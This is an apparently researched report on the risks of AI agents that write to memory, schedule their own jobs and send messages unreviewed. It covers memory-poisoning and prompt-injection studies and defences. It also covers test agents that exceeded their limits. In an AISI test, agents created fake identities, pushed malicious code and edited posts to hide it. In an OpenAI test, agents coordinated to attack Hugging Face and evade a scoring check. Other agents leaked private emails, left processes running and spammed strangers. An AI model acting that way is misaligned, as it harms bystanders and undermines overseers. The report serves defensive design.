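Kwon's agents had to rely on one false fact, whereas *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories contained both correct and misleading entries. The benchmark covers 36 types of risk in seven domains: healthcare, mental health, finance, food safety, privacy, transport and customer service. One risk type is the "persistent consent fallacy", in which the agent treats permission given once as permanent. Most of the misleading entries are largely accurate but lack a caveat. For example, an entry might record that a medicine relieves headaches but omit who shouldn't take it.

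The benchmark has 108 question cases and 83 workflow cases, which take place in 20 simulated settings such as email and online shopping. In the workflow cases, the agent's memory contains records of past jobs that appeared to succeed but included an unsafe step, such as sharing a document without checking who should see it. Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the agent's response is saved to memory after each round. In some versions, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

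Nine models gave unsafe answers to an average of 76% of questions in the first round, ranging from 49% for GPT-5 to 89% for GPT-4o. The misleading memories clearly made answers worse in the three models that the researchers also tested without memory. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 27% instead of 67%, and two Qwen3 models had rates of 43% and 51% instead of about 85%.

The workflow results are less informative about memory. The average rate was again about 76% in the first round, but the two Qwen3 models had rates of 77% to 78% with or without memory. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78% to 89% over the three rounds without memory, which suggests the later requests were harder. A rise between rounds is therefore weak evidence that a memory is getting worse. The effect of biased feedback is clearer. In the third round of questions, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 78% of the time with the feedback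 and 59% without it.

An instruction to be critical of stored content lowered the first-round average for questions from 76% to 56% but had little effect on workflows. Giving the agent web search and a tool for correcting misleading entries worked better on the questions, with first-round rates of 16% for GPT-5 and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This counts against a blanket denial of memory writes, because the correction tool writes to memory. The experiment doesn't show whether saving the correction mattered or whether checking the facts before answering was enough. With biased feedback, GPT-5's rate still rose to 46% by the third round.

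Claude Opus 4.5 generated the memory entries, and people reviewed them. The benchmark therefore measures how models react to a bad memory, not how often agents acquire one. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### What an outsider can plant

Estimates of how easily an attacker can poison an agent's memory depend on how much access researchers assume the attacker has. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming direct access to the memory or the agent, which would require the user's login details. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an attack that works through ordinary queries was tested largely under idealised conditions. The attack's designers claimed that it planted records more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

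Dash and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who can only put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. This attacker can't see or edit the memory, pose as the user or change the agent's instructions. The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. On average across the types of attack, the planted content reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. When it did, it affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

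Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design differences. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, which makes it good at remembering but also easier to poison. OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. The study used only one model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the researchers supplied the planted text directly instead of having the agent fetch it.

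Newer models are also vulnerable. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested six of them against an attacker who controls only a document that the user shares. When the attacker tried to plant a false preference or belief, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the attacker tried to influence the agent's later actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. A false memory usually had no effect on unrelated requests. On related requests, the full attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversation tests and 3% to 66% of agent-action tests, depending on the model.

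The researchers then tried some of their successful attacks on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. These results show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they overstate how often an arbitrary attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

Security company Radware found a more serious case in ChatGPT. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the user had to share a malicious file only once for its instructions to enter ChatGPT's memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task, which in the demonstration was leaking private data, before answering any message, even in a new chat. OpenAI normally prevented ChatGPT from using memory and connected apps such as Gmail in the same chat. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*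 reports that the planted rules bypassed this restriction, but it doesn't give a success rate. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and it was fixed on 16 December.

Ordinary businesses have also tried to plant content in AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that open an assistant with a request already filled in. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

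### Defences that keep memory writable

Attaching a source to every note would help the baker investigate a suspicious entry, but Kwon's results suggest that a label alone won't make a model cautious. Adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's false fact reduced wrongful grants from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrongful grants, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Labels also don't protect against the links that Microsoft found, because the planted request arrives as if the user had typed it.

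Two other measures worked better in Kwon's tests. Instructing the memory product to preserve expressions of doubt cut wrongful grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% and kept confident statements usable, but an attacker can defeat this by writing confidently. Checking the memory against a reliable staff directory produced the right decision every time on the three models tested. The baker could keep her own list of people who may approve orders and have the program consult it regardless of what the agent remembers. Such a check protects only decisions for which a reliable second source exists.

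Expiry limits how long a bad note can last. Lam and colleagues suggest giving each memory a weight that falls with the time *t* since the agent last retrieved it:

*w*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ)

Here η sets how quickly the weight falls and κ sets the shape of the decline. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, the weight is 0.37 after 30 days without use. With a threshold of 0.2, the program would remove the note after about 48 days. But the count restarts whenever the agent retrieves the note, so a note recording a false permission would never expire if the agent retrieved it every week. Counting from the date of writing would fix that, but it would also discard old facts that are still true. Under either rule, the false note can do harm before it expires.

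Another option is to keep facts and instructions in separate stores and let only the user write instructions. A planted order to forward every invoice would then have no authority, at least if the software or the model respects the separation. But a false statement stored as a fact can have the same effect as an instruction. "Alice is an administrator" contains no command, yet it led Kwon's agents to open the system to her. The note about Tom would also count as a fact.

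Dash and colleagues tested whether four filters designed for prompt injection could keep poisoned content out of memory. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attempts with recognisable signs of an attack, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve the overall result. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that cleaning the memory also gives only partial protection. Poisoned memories shifted the response towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in 27% with cleaning. Content that arrived through tools or other agents was more damaging than content from the user, which is a reason for particular care with subagents.

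Designers can also tell the model not to save memories from outside material. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to search for the most effective wording of this instruction, then let the attacker adapt to it. The table shows how often the model saved a false preference or belief.

| Model | No defence (%) | Improved prompt (%) | Improved prompt, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
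| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

This is a large improvement for every model. Two models saved nothing even after the attack was adapted, which suggests that a writable memory can resist at least this kind of attack. But testing only the original attack would have made Kimi K2.6 look nearly safe. Marking outside text as untrusted worked better for Kimi, at 3.2% against the adapted attack, but left DeepSeek at 67.4%.

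### Allowing no writes

If nothing an agent reads can enter its memory, a planted instruction can't persist there, even if the model doesn't recognise it as an attack. The baker then has to save useful notes herself, and she might approve a false one, especially if the agent suggests it without giving the source.

Removing an agent's memory tool doesn't always keep bad content out of its memory. In some of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a separate program watched the conversation and decided what to remember, so the agent needed no memory tool. False preferences and beliefs still entered memory in 14% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The automatic summaries that Dash and colleagues describe present the same problem. To prevent this, a designer also has to turn off those processes and remove any bad notes already in memory.

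A complete ban on writes does not stop an injection that succeeds within a single run. In another of Radware's demonstrations, ChatGPT read a malicious email while carrying out a request in Gmail and leaked private data immediately, without first saving anything. The email also stays in the mailbox, where a later run may read it again, but it then reaches the model as an email with a sender rather than as a note among the baker's own instructions. If she deletes the email, no saved copy of its instructions remains for her agent to follow the next morning.

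## What happens when an agent can schedule its own further work

A scheduled job starts a run by itself, whether or not anyone still wants the work, whereas a note in an agent's memory has no effect until another run loads it. If scheduled runs can also create jobs, the number of jobs can grow without anyone asking for more.

### From a stored prompt to a delivered result

A job in Hermes is a short record in a file, with a prompt, a schedule, the next run time, a delivery target and the number of times to repeat. The scheduler checks the list once a minute, runs each due job in a fresh session and delivers the reply. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* adds that the scheduler first takes a lock, so that overlapping checks can't start the same job twice, and finishes by calculating the next run time and updating the record.

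A one-off job ends after it runs. A recurring job continues until somebody removes it or it reaches a repeat limit set by its creator. The job is saved in a file on disk, so restarting the computer doesn't end it. If the computer was off when several runs of a job were due, Hermes by default runs it only once to catch up.

The fresh session loads persistent memory but no earlier conversation, and the agent can't ask what its prompt meant during a scheduled run, so the prompt has to supply everything else. Nous Research gives "Check on that server issue" as an example of a bad prompt. The good version names the server, the command to run and the web address to test.

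### When the agent creates the job

When the baker's agent schedules its hourly check for the mill's answer, it stores its own summary of what she wanted as the prompt for each run, and she may never read that summary. If the summary leaves out that she needs the flour only for Saturday's market, every later run starts from the same incomplete instruction.

A stored prompt stays the same, unlike a memory that a model keeps rewriting, so it becomes outdated as circumstances change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a scheduled agent may encounter changed policies, expired assumptions or people its work didn't previously affect. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks for a weekly reminder to check a software integration. Six months later, the user has changed teams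 and the integration no longer exists, but the job still runs every week and posts to an archived channel.

Scheduling can also give a planted instruction more authority. An instruction in an email reaches the model as tool output. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), if an attacker persuades the agent to schedule that instruction, the software later delivers it as a user's message, so to the model it looks like something the baker typed.

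The user probably won't be there when a scheduled task runs, which is a problem for any safeguard that depends on asking her. The Hermes agent normally asks the user before running a command that matches a list of dangerous patterns. In scheduled runs, it used to approve all such commands automatically because nobody was there to answer. teknium1, a contributor to the project, described this as a potential security hole and added a setting that blocks these commands by default.

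In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how long a planted task keeps working. They used Nanobot, a small open-source agent program that wakes its agent every half hour and tells it to carry out the tasks listed in a file, which the agent can edit. In each of 30 test cases, the researchers hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add a harmful task to the file, such as sending private data to an outside address. They then woke a fresh agent five times with no user present. The table shows in how many of the 30 cases each model saved the task and later carried it out.

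| Model | Saved the task | Carried it out in the first later run | Carried it out in the fifth later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the task. But across the five models, agents were still carrying out 50 of the 62 saved tasks in the fifth run. The slight decline could easily be due to chance. There is little reason to expect a larger one, because every run starts fresh and reads the same file.

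The agents didn't clean up the schedule in later runs either. In a further test with three of the models, Xu and colleagues told the agents that they could inspect and edit the file and should challenge suspicious entries, but no agent changed or deleted an entry on its own initiative. A general instruction to be cautious about stored content worked better, mainly by preventing the agent from saving the task. It reduced the number of saved tasks from 12 to 1 with GLM-5 and from 3 to 0 with Claude, but had no such effect with Qwen. These results favour blocking the write over relying on agents to notice a bad job later. But Nanobot's agent edited the schedule with an ordinary file-writing tool, so a designer would have to protect the schedule file as well as withhold any scheduling tool.

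### How the number of jobs can grow

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether scheduled runs can create jobs. As with the earlier calculation about memory, the numbers are illustrative. Suppose each one-off job creates an average of 0.8 more, because some runs find nothing to follow up and others find two loose ends. The first job leads to an average of 0.8 jobs, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The expected total, including the first job, is:

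1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If *m* is the average number of new jobs per job, the expected total is 1 / (1 − *m*) when *m* is below 1. It rises quickly as *m* approaches 1, to 10 jobs at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. At 1 or above, the expected total is infinite. With an average of 1.2, the 38th generation would contain about 1,000 jobs. If each job ran an hour after the one that created it, the agent would reach that generation in less than two days.

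A chain of jobs can die out even when each job creates more than one new job on average. If each job has a 60% chance of creating two more and a 40% chance of creating none, the average is 1.2, but two thirds of chains still die out. A developer who tested the agent once or twice could easily see nothing wrong.

Recurring jobs can multiply faster than one-off jobs because the original job keeps running. If each daily job adds another daily job every time it runs, the number doubles each day, and one job becomes 1,024 in ten days, after 1,023 runs. A chain of one-off jobs eventually dies out if each run adds fewer than one new job on average, but recurring jobs that nobody removes will multiply at any average above zero. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of adding a daily job, one job would become about 17 in thirty days on average.

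These calculations assume that jobs behave independently and that the average stays the same. An agent that checks the existing list might create fewer jobs as the list gets longer. But a shared problem could add several jobs at once. For example, if the mail server went down, every job that needed it might schedule a retry.

Banning scheduled runs from creating jobs prevents this growth. The one-off job leads to no others, so the total is one instead of five or an unlimited number. The daily job remains a single job and runs ten times in ten days. Jobs can still accumulate, because the main agent can create them during a conversation. If the baker's assistant added one daily job every day, the baker would have ten after ten days, and they would have run 55 times in total. But each new job would require a conversation with her.

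### Hermes's guard and its opt-in

Hermes has this ban by default. Nous Research says the purpose is to prevent "runaway scheduling loops".

A single tool handles every change to the list of jobs, so withholding it from a scheduled run prevents the run from editing or removing jobs as well as creating them. Suppose the baker wants the agent to watch for the mill's answer, tell her once and then stop. A scheduled run can report the answer but can't remove its own job, so the checks continue needlessly until she removes the job or it reaches its repeat limit. A narrower rule that let a run remove its own job but not create any would avoid this and still keep the number of jobs from growing.

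An operator can switch the permission on with one line in the configuration file. Nous Research suggests several uses for it. A scheduled job can arrange a one-off follow-up or change how often it runs. A "cron librarian" can review all the jobs, remove or update old ones, and add new ones. A monitoring job can remove itself after reporting what it was waiting for, as the baker wanted.

When Hermes permits agents to schedule jobs, those jobs go into the same list as the user's own, where the user can edit or remove them. Hermes also sends their results to a real destination rather than to the finished run that created them. Nous Research advises users to write prompts that tell the agent to update existing jobs instead of creating new ones. These measures make the jobs easier to manage, but none of them limits how many an agent can create. The prompts would slow the growth in the number of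 jobs only if the model followed them.

### What the other limits leave open

Hermes has several other controls over scheduled work, and they apply whether or not the permission is on.

| Control | What it does | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a job paused | Prevents scheduled runs until somebody resumes the job | Manual runs, or a job that the agent creates in the usual active state |
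| Global pause | Prevents all scheduled runs from starting | Runs already under way, manual runs, and overdue jobs catching up after the pause |
| Cancelling a run | Stops the current run | The next scheduled run, or the effects of anything already done |
| User's choice of model | Prevents the agent from moving a job to a different model | Any number of runs on the model the user chose |
| Scan of job prompts | Blocks hidden characters and obvious attempts to steal passwords or keys | An ordinary task that nobody wants |
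| Warning after three failures in a row | Suggests that the user fix, pause or remove the job | A job that succeeds at something useless |

Creating jobs in a paused state comes closest to an approval gate, because a person can read each job's prompt before its first run. But Nous Research says this is not a security boundary against an operator who can run jobs. The main agent can also bypass it, because its scheduling tool can resume jobs as well as create them.

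The global pause is useful in an emergency, but it only postpones the work. If 1,024 daily jobs came due during a pause, they would all be ready to run when it ended. The user would have to remove the unwanted jobs before lifting the pause.

An outdated job may also be hard to notice. The hourly check for the mill's answer would keep succeeding after the flour arrived, so it would never trigger a failure warning. A job can also suppress its own message when it has nothing to report, which Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* recommends for monitoring jobs to avoid pointless notifications. The baker then has less to remind her that the job exists.

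### Limiting the rate instead

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a program that lets a long-running agent schedule its own work sessions, but by default allows only 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. When the agent reaches either limit, the program skips jobs until the hour is over.

At one cycle per job, the cap would allow at most 480 runs and 12 million tokens a day, however many jobs the agent had created. The thousand or so jobs in the doubling example would need more than two days to run once each. The cap limits how many tokens runaway scheduling can use each day, but not how long it lasts. A useless job that stays within the cap could run for years. If there were too many jobs, the baker's morning summary might be skipped.

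Another argument for agent schedules is that they make agents easier to control. *Synergy* (2026), which presents a general-purpose agent with its own agenda, argues that scheduled work is "considerably more governable" than an agent that is always on. Each scheduled task has a definite trigger and leaves its own record. This is a good reason to prefer a visible list of jobs to a process that never stops, but a weaker reason to let the agent add to the list, since a person could create the same jobs and get the same records.

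### Jobs and processes left running

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the most detailed account of leftover work. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in agents with memory, email and access to the chat service Discord. In one set of tests, a person who didn't own the agents tried to draw them into endless work.

A tester first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, but Ash stopped after about three minutes. The tester then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and the other to watch it, and said the setup was complete. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill. But it left the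 two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In a third test, a conversation between Ash and another agent, Flux, ended by itself after about six minutes. In the fourth, the tester told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a cron job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

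Usage was small, about an eighth of what Springdrift allows in one hour. But in two of the four tests, a short chat request left something running indefinitely on the owner's server. The relay instruction had no natural end, so the person who gave it was partly responsible. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures and didn't estimate how common they are. They also didn't report that the leftover scripts or the cron job created further jobs, so the study documents work that didn't stop rather than the runaway growth in the calculations.

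Hermes's guard wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the agents started the work during conversations rather than in scheduled runs. Withholding the scheduling tool from the main agent as well might have stopped Flux's cron job, but not Ash's scripts, which needed only a command line. Such scripts wouldn't appear in a list of scheduled jobs, and pausing the scheduler would leave them running. Nous Research's *secure hermes on a work machine* describes how an operator can block particular terminal commands, but the operator would have to anticipate which command an agent might use.

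Agent products can also start or resume work without the agent scheduling anything. In *My cloud environment burned all my tokens in 48h*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in August 2026 that it had started several cloud agents without a clear request. Two of them reportedly ran for about 48 hours, with 199 and 264 runs, and together used 384 million tokens, including cached tokens. Nobody has independently verified the report. In another forum thread, *AI agent triggered itself when I was at lunch*, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff accepts that an agent shouldn't resume by itself when a computer wakes from sleep if the user hasn't answered its question. In both cases, the fault seems to lie in the software around the agent, so denying the agent a scheduling tool wouldn't have helped.

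Even when a user notices a leftover task, the agent may fail to stop it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested background tasks in three coding agents. Codex stopped its task. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process was still running in all five trials. A scheduled task also returned when the researchers resumed a saved Claude Code session, although it didn't run in the non-interactive mode they were using. The results apply only to the versions tested, and the researchers have notified the companies. Until Anthropic fixes the fault, users of that version have to check the computer's own list of processes to be sure a task has stopped.

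## What happens when an agent can send messages nobody reviews

A user can remove a scheduled job or correct a false note in a file, but a sent message is on somebody else's computer. Its recipients may have no connection with the agent's task, and they may act on what they read.

### What sets sending apart

An owner can't recall a message after an agent sends it. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as the owner of the agent Ash invented an emergency in which a named man was trying to hurt people, and told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. The real owner could have sent a correction, but the accusation would still have been in every recipient's inbox. In another test, Ash tried to delete an email in its own account that contained a secret. It had no tool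 for deleting email, so it wiped its local mail setup instead, and the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

A message also goes out in somebody's name. If the baker's agent orders forty sacks from her address, the mill has good reason to treat the order as hers. Recipients may also blame the wrong party. In late 2025, agents in AI Village, an experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals on the internet, signed their emails with the names of the models they ran on. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reports seeing comments from people outraged at Anthropic because an email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", though Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

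Unlike the baker, the people an agent writes to or about did not choose to use it. Ash wrote an account of its first week of email outreach and published it on Discord and Moltbook, a social network for agents. The post named six researchers without their consent, and one complained of a privacy violation.

Finally, an agent's messages can leak private data. A tester who didn't own Ash claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the tester, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number that was in one of its owner's emails. When the tester asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the social security and bank account numbers. *UDora* (2025) describes a similar leak from an agent that answers Gmail messages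 automatically. The agent's prompt told it not to reveal private information, but it disclosed the contents of all recent emails after the researchers sent it emails with text optimised to mislead the model. That agent used GPT-4o, now an old model.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had unrestricted command-line access and no limits on their tools, against OpenClaw's security advice, so an ordinary user's agent might not behave the same way.

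### Thank-you emails from AI Village

The best-documented case without an attacker is AI Village, which the non-profit Sage built. Each agent has its own computer and a Google account with Gmail, and the agents had been writing to strangers for some time before anyone outside the project paid much attention. In October 2025, while working to reduce global poverty, they emailed more than 50 charities and other non-governmental organisations. AI Digest, which publishes the project's records, reports no replies. According to its post *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to such organisations and to game journalists within two weeks, and most contained factual errors or fabrications. In the version of the post that Willison quotes, the agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody.

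On 22 December, the staff asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes what followed, in a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain inaccuracies. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11, mostly to software developers and others in computing. The agents developed a strict procedure for verifying each act, but it only checked that Gmail had reported the message as sent and that the message appeared in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day, the count had reached 157 acts, with one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

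One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison reconstructed its history from the project's logs. Opus found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, then wrote and sent the email over four short sessions, each continuing from a status report on the last. It sent the email about six minutes after finding the address, and nobody reviewed the text. Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied to the agents with the single word "Stop," and Dan Abramov, another prominent programmer, told them that spamming people was not a kindness.

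On 26 December, the staff updated the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited emails. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source software instead, so the staff also forbade them to propose code changes or post comments on GitHub, which hosts many such projects. In a response that Willison published, Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, said the staff should probably have changed the prompt sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty. He also said he expected the emails had wasted very little of people's time.

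Binksmith may be right about how much time each person lost, but the sender's estimate of what a message is worth to a stranger was always unreliable. Willison argues that the problem was sending email to strangers without human review, not the factual errors that had earlier concerned AI Digest. The email to Pike supports his argument. It praised real achievements, so a more accurate model could have sent much the same text and received the same reply.

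The project later replaced the outright ban with prior approval. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that an agent that wants to contact a real person, or post on a site meant for people, must submit the recipient and the content to the staff. The staff approve it only if it offers the recipient substantial value, because they had found that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first or to write to AI systems outside the project.

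This arrangement is weaker than enforcing approval in software. Staff tell the agents to ask for permission, and under the prompt, an agent must not proceed if staff refuse. Binksmith doesn't describe any block on the Gmail accounts. Willison first thought a prompt was a poor substitute for disabling the accounts, but concluded that the project needed a prompt anyway. An agent with unrestricted use of a browser could register for free email elsewhere.

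### Contacting strangers to finish a task

The AI Village agents wrote to people because their goal involved pleasing people. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents contacted strangers to try to solve a technical problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models. In each run, the agent had to complete a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

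Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. But the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, along with its instructions for using them.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. The maintainer refused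 the proposal, and a member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but considered the margin narrow in several cases because avoiding harm had depended on people being careful.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model developers' filters for dangerous hacking activity, so the public could not have used the models in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. The prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and it is unclear how far the agent recognised that the people were real.

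A designer who removes an agent's email tool but leaves open web access hasn't removed its ability to send messages. AISI gave its agents internet access only so that they could download tools, but they also set up accounts and wrote to people. Staff discovered this only after a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run.

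### When one agent writes to another

If the mill also uses an agent to read its email, the baker's message becomes part of that agent's prompt. A wrong quantity or a planted instruction then passes from one agent to the other without a person seeing it.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack called ComPromptMized, in which an email contains a prompt that copies itself. An email assistant reads the prompt and includes it in messages to its user's contacts, whose assistants do the same, without anyone clicking on anything. Like scheduled jobs that create more jobs, the prompt can keep spreading if each affected assistant passes it on to more than one other on average. If an assistant writes to 30 people, it is enough for more than one in 30 of them to have an assistant that also passes it on, provided their contacts don't overlap much. An assistant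 that can only save drafts stops the spread, unless its user sends the draft without noticing the strange text.

An agent can also spread instructions without being told to. A tester in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The tester, who could still edit the document, then added invented holidays with rules for how Ash should behave. The rules for one holiday called for Ash to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the rules, although neither the tester nor the document had told it to share them.

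But when another tester asked an agent to post a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions for other agents, the agent decoded the text, recognised the attack and refused. Messages between agents can also be useful. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, how to download research papers. When the first method failed, they worked out how their computers differed and found a method that worked.

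But agreement between agents can be weaker evidence than it seems. Doug and Mira both received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. They were right to reject the email, but they checked by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it was genuine. Each then treated the other's agreement as support. If the account had been stolen, both would have trusted the impostor.

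Conversations between agents can also produce lasting instructions. In the relay test, Ash and Flux had to keep answering each other, and they designed a protocol for working together and saved it as a reusable skill. *Agents of Chaos* reports that the conversation lasted nine days, but the online version puts it at about an hour and adds that the agents stopped their relay jobs themselves.

In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared system meant for installing software. Over about five days, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an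 improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Both instructions and errors spread on the board. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also believed that the scoring system would inspect how they had reached their answers. The future coordinator was told this on arrival by the agent that started the board. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, yet most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack was about ways to get around it.

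This was an observation, not an experiment, so it can't show how many agents would have misbehaved if they had remained isolated. Wijk and colleagues do report that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have done alone. The investigators missed a small share of the communication. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

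### Four designs for outgoing messages

A designer can prevent an agent from sending anything, let it write drafts, restrict it to certain recipients or let it message anyone. The table shows what each option would mean for the baker.

| Design | What the agent does | What can still go wrong | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending | Mentions in the summary that the mill needs an answer | The summary is wrong and misleads her | She writes every message |
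| Drafts | Writes an answer for her to check and send | She sends a draft without reading it properly | Nothing goes out until she looks |
| Fixed recipients | Answers the mill but nobody else | It orders too much or tells the mill something private | New customers wait for her |
| Free sending | Answers anyone at any hour | All four harms | Very little, until she has to repair a mistake |

Blocking an agent from sending messages limits it little when its job is to inform its user, because the surrounding software can deliver the result. It limits the agent much more when its job is dealing with other people. Binksmith gave the AI Village agents email to see how well they could run a shop or organise an event, and an agent can't do much of either without contacting anyone.

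Drafts keep most of the labour savings, since correcting a reply usually takes less time than writing one. According to *Approving actions*, a guide to Octolane's sales software, emails written by its agents always wait for a person to edit, approve or dismiss them, while internal changes, such as creating a contact record, happen automatically. A draft also lets the baker see the recipient and the contents together, so she can catch a private detail that is harmless in her own files but shouldn't go to the mill.

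The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. After the complaints in December, the AI Village agents built a website where people could ask for help. They sent Binksmith a request for approval and spent the afternoon checking for his answer, which never came. In Exolvra's software, an unanswered approval request eventually expires and counts as a rejection. A customer may then get no reply instead of a late one, and the agent may do something else that its user didn't expect.

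Reviewers can also stop reading carefully. If the baker's agent wrote 40 drafts a day and one in 200 contained a serious error, she would find about one every five days and might well begin to skim. Some software makes it easier to approve messages without reading them closely. Valley's *Managing Approvals* explains that users of its sales outreach tool can approve several messages at once, and that approving a sequence releases the first message and every follow-up. The follow-ups go out on a schedule, possibly days later, when the reason for sending them may have changed. A person has approved each message, but the protection depends on whether that person read it and whether it is still appropriate when it goes out.

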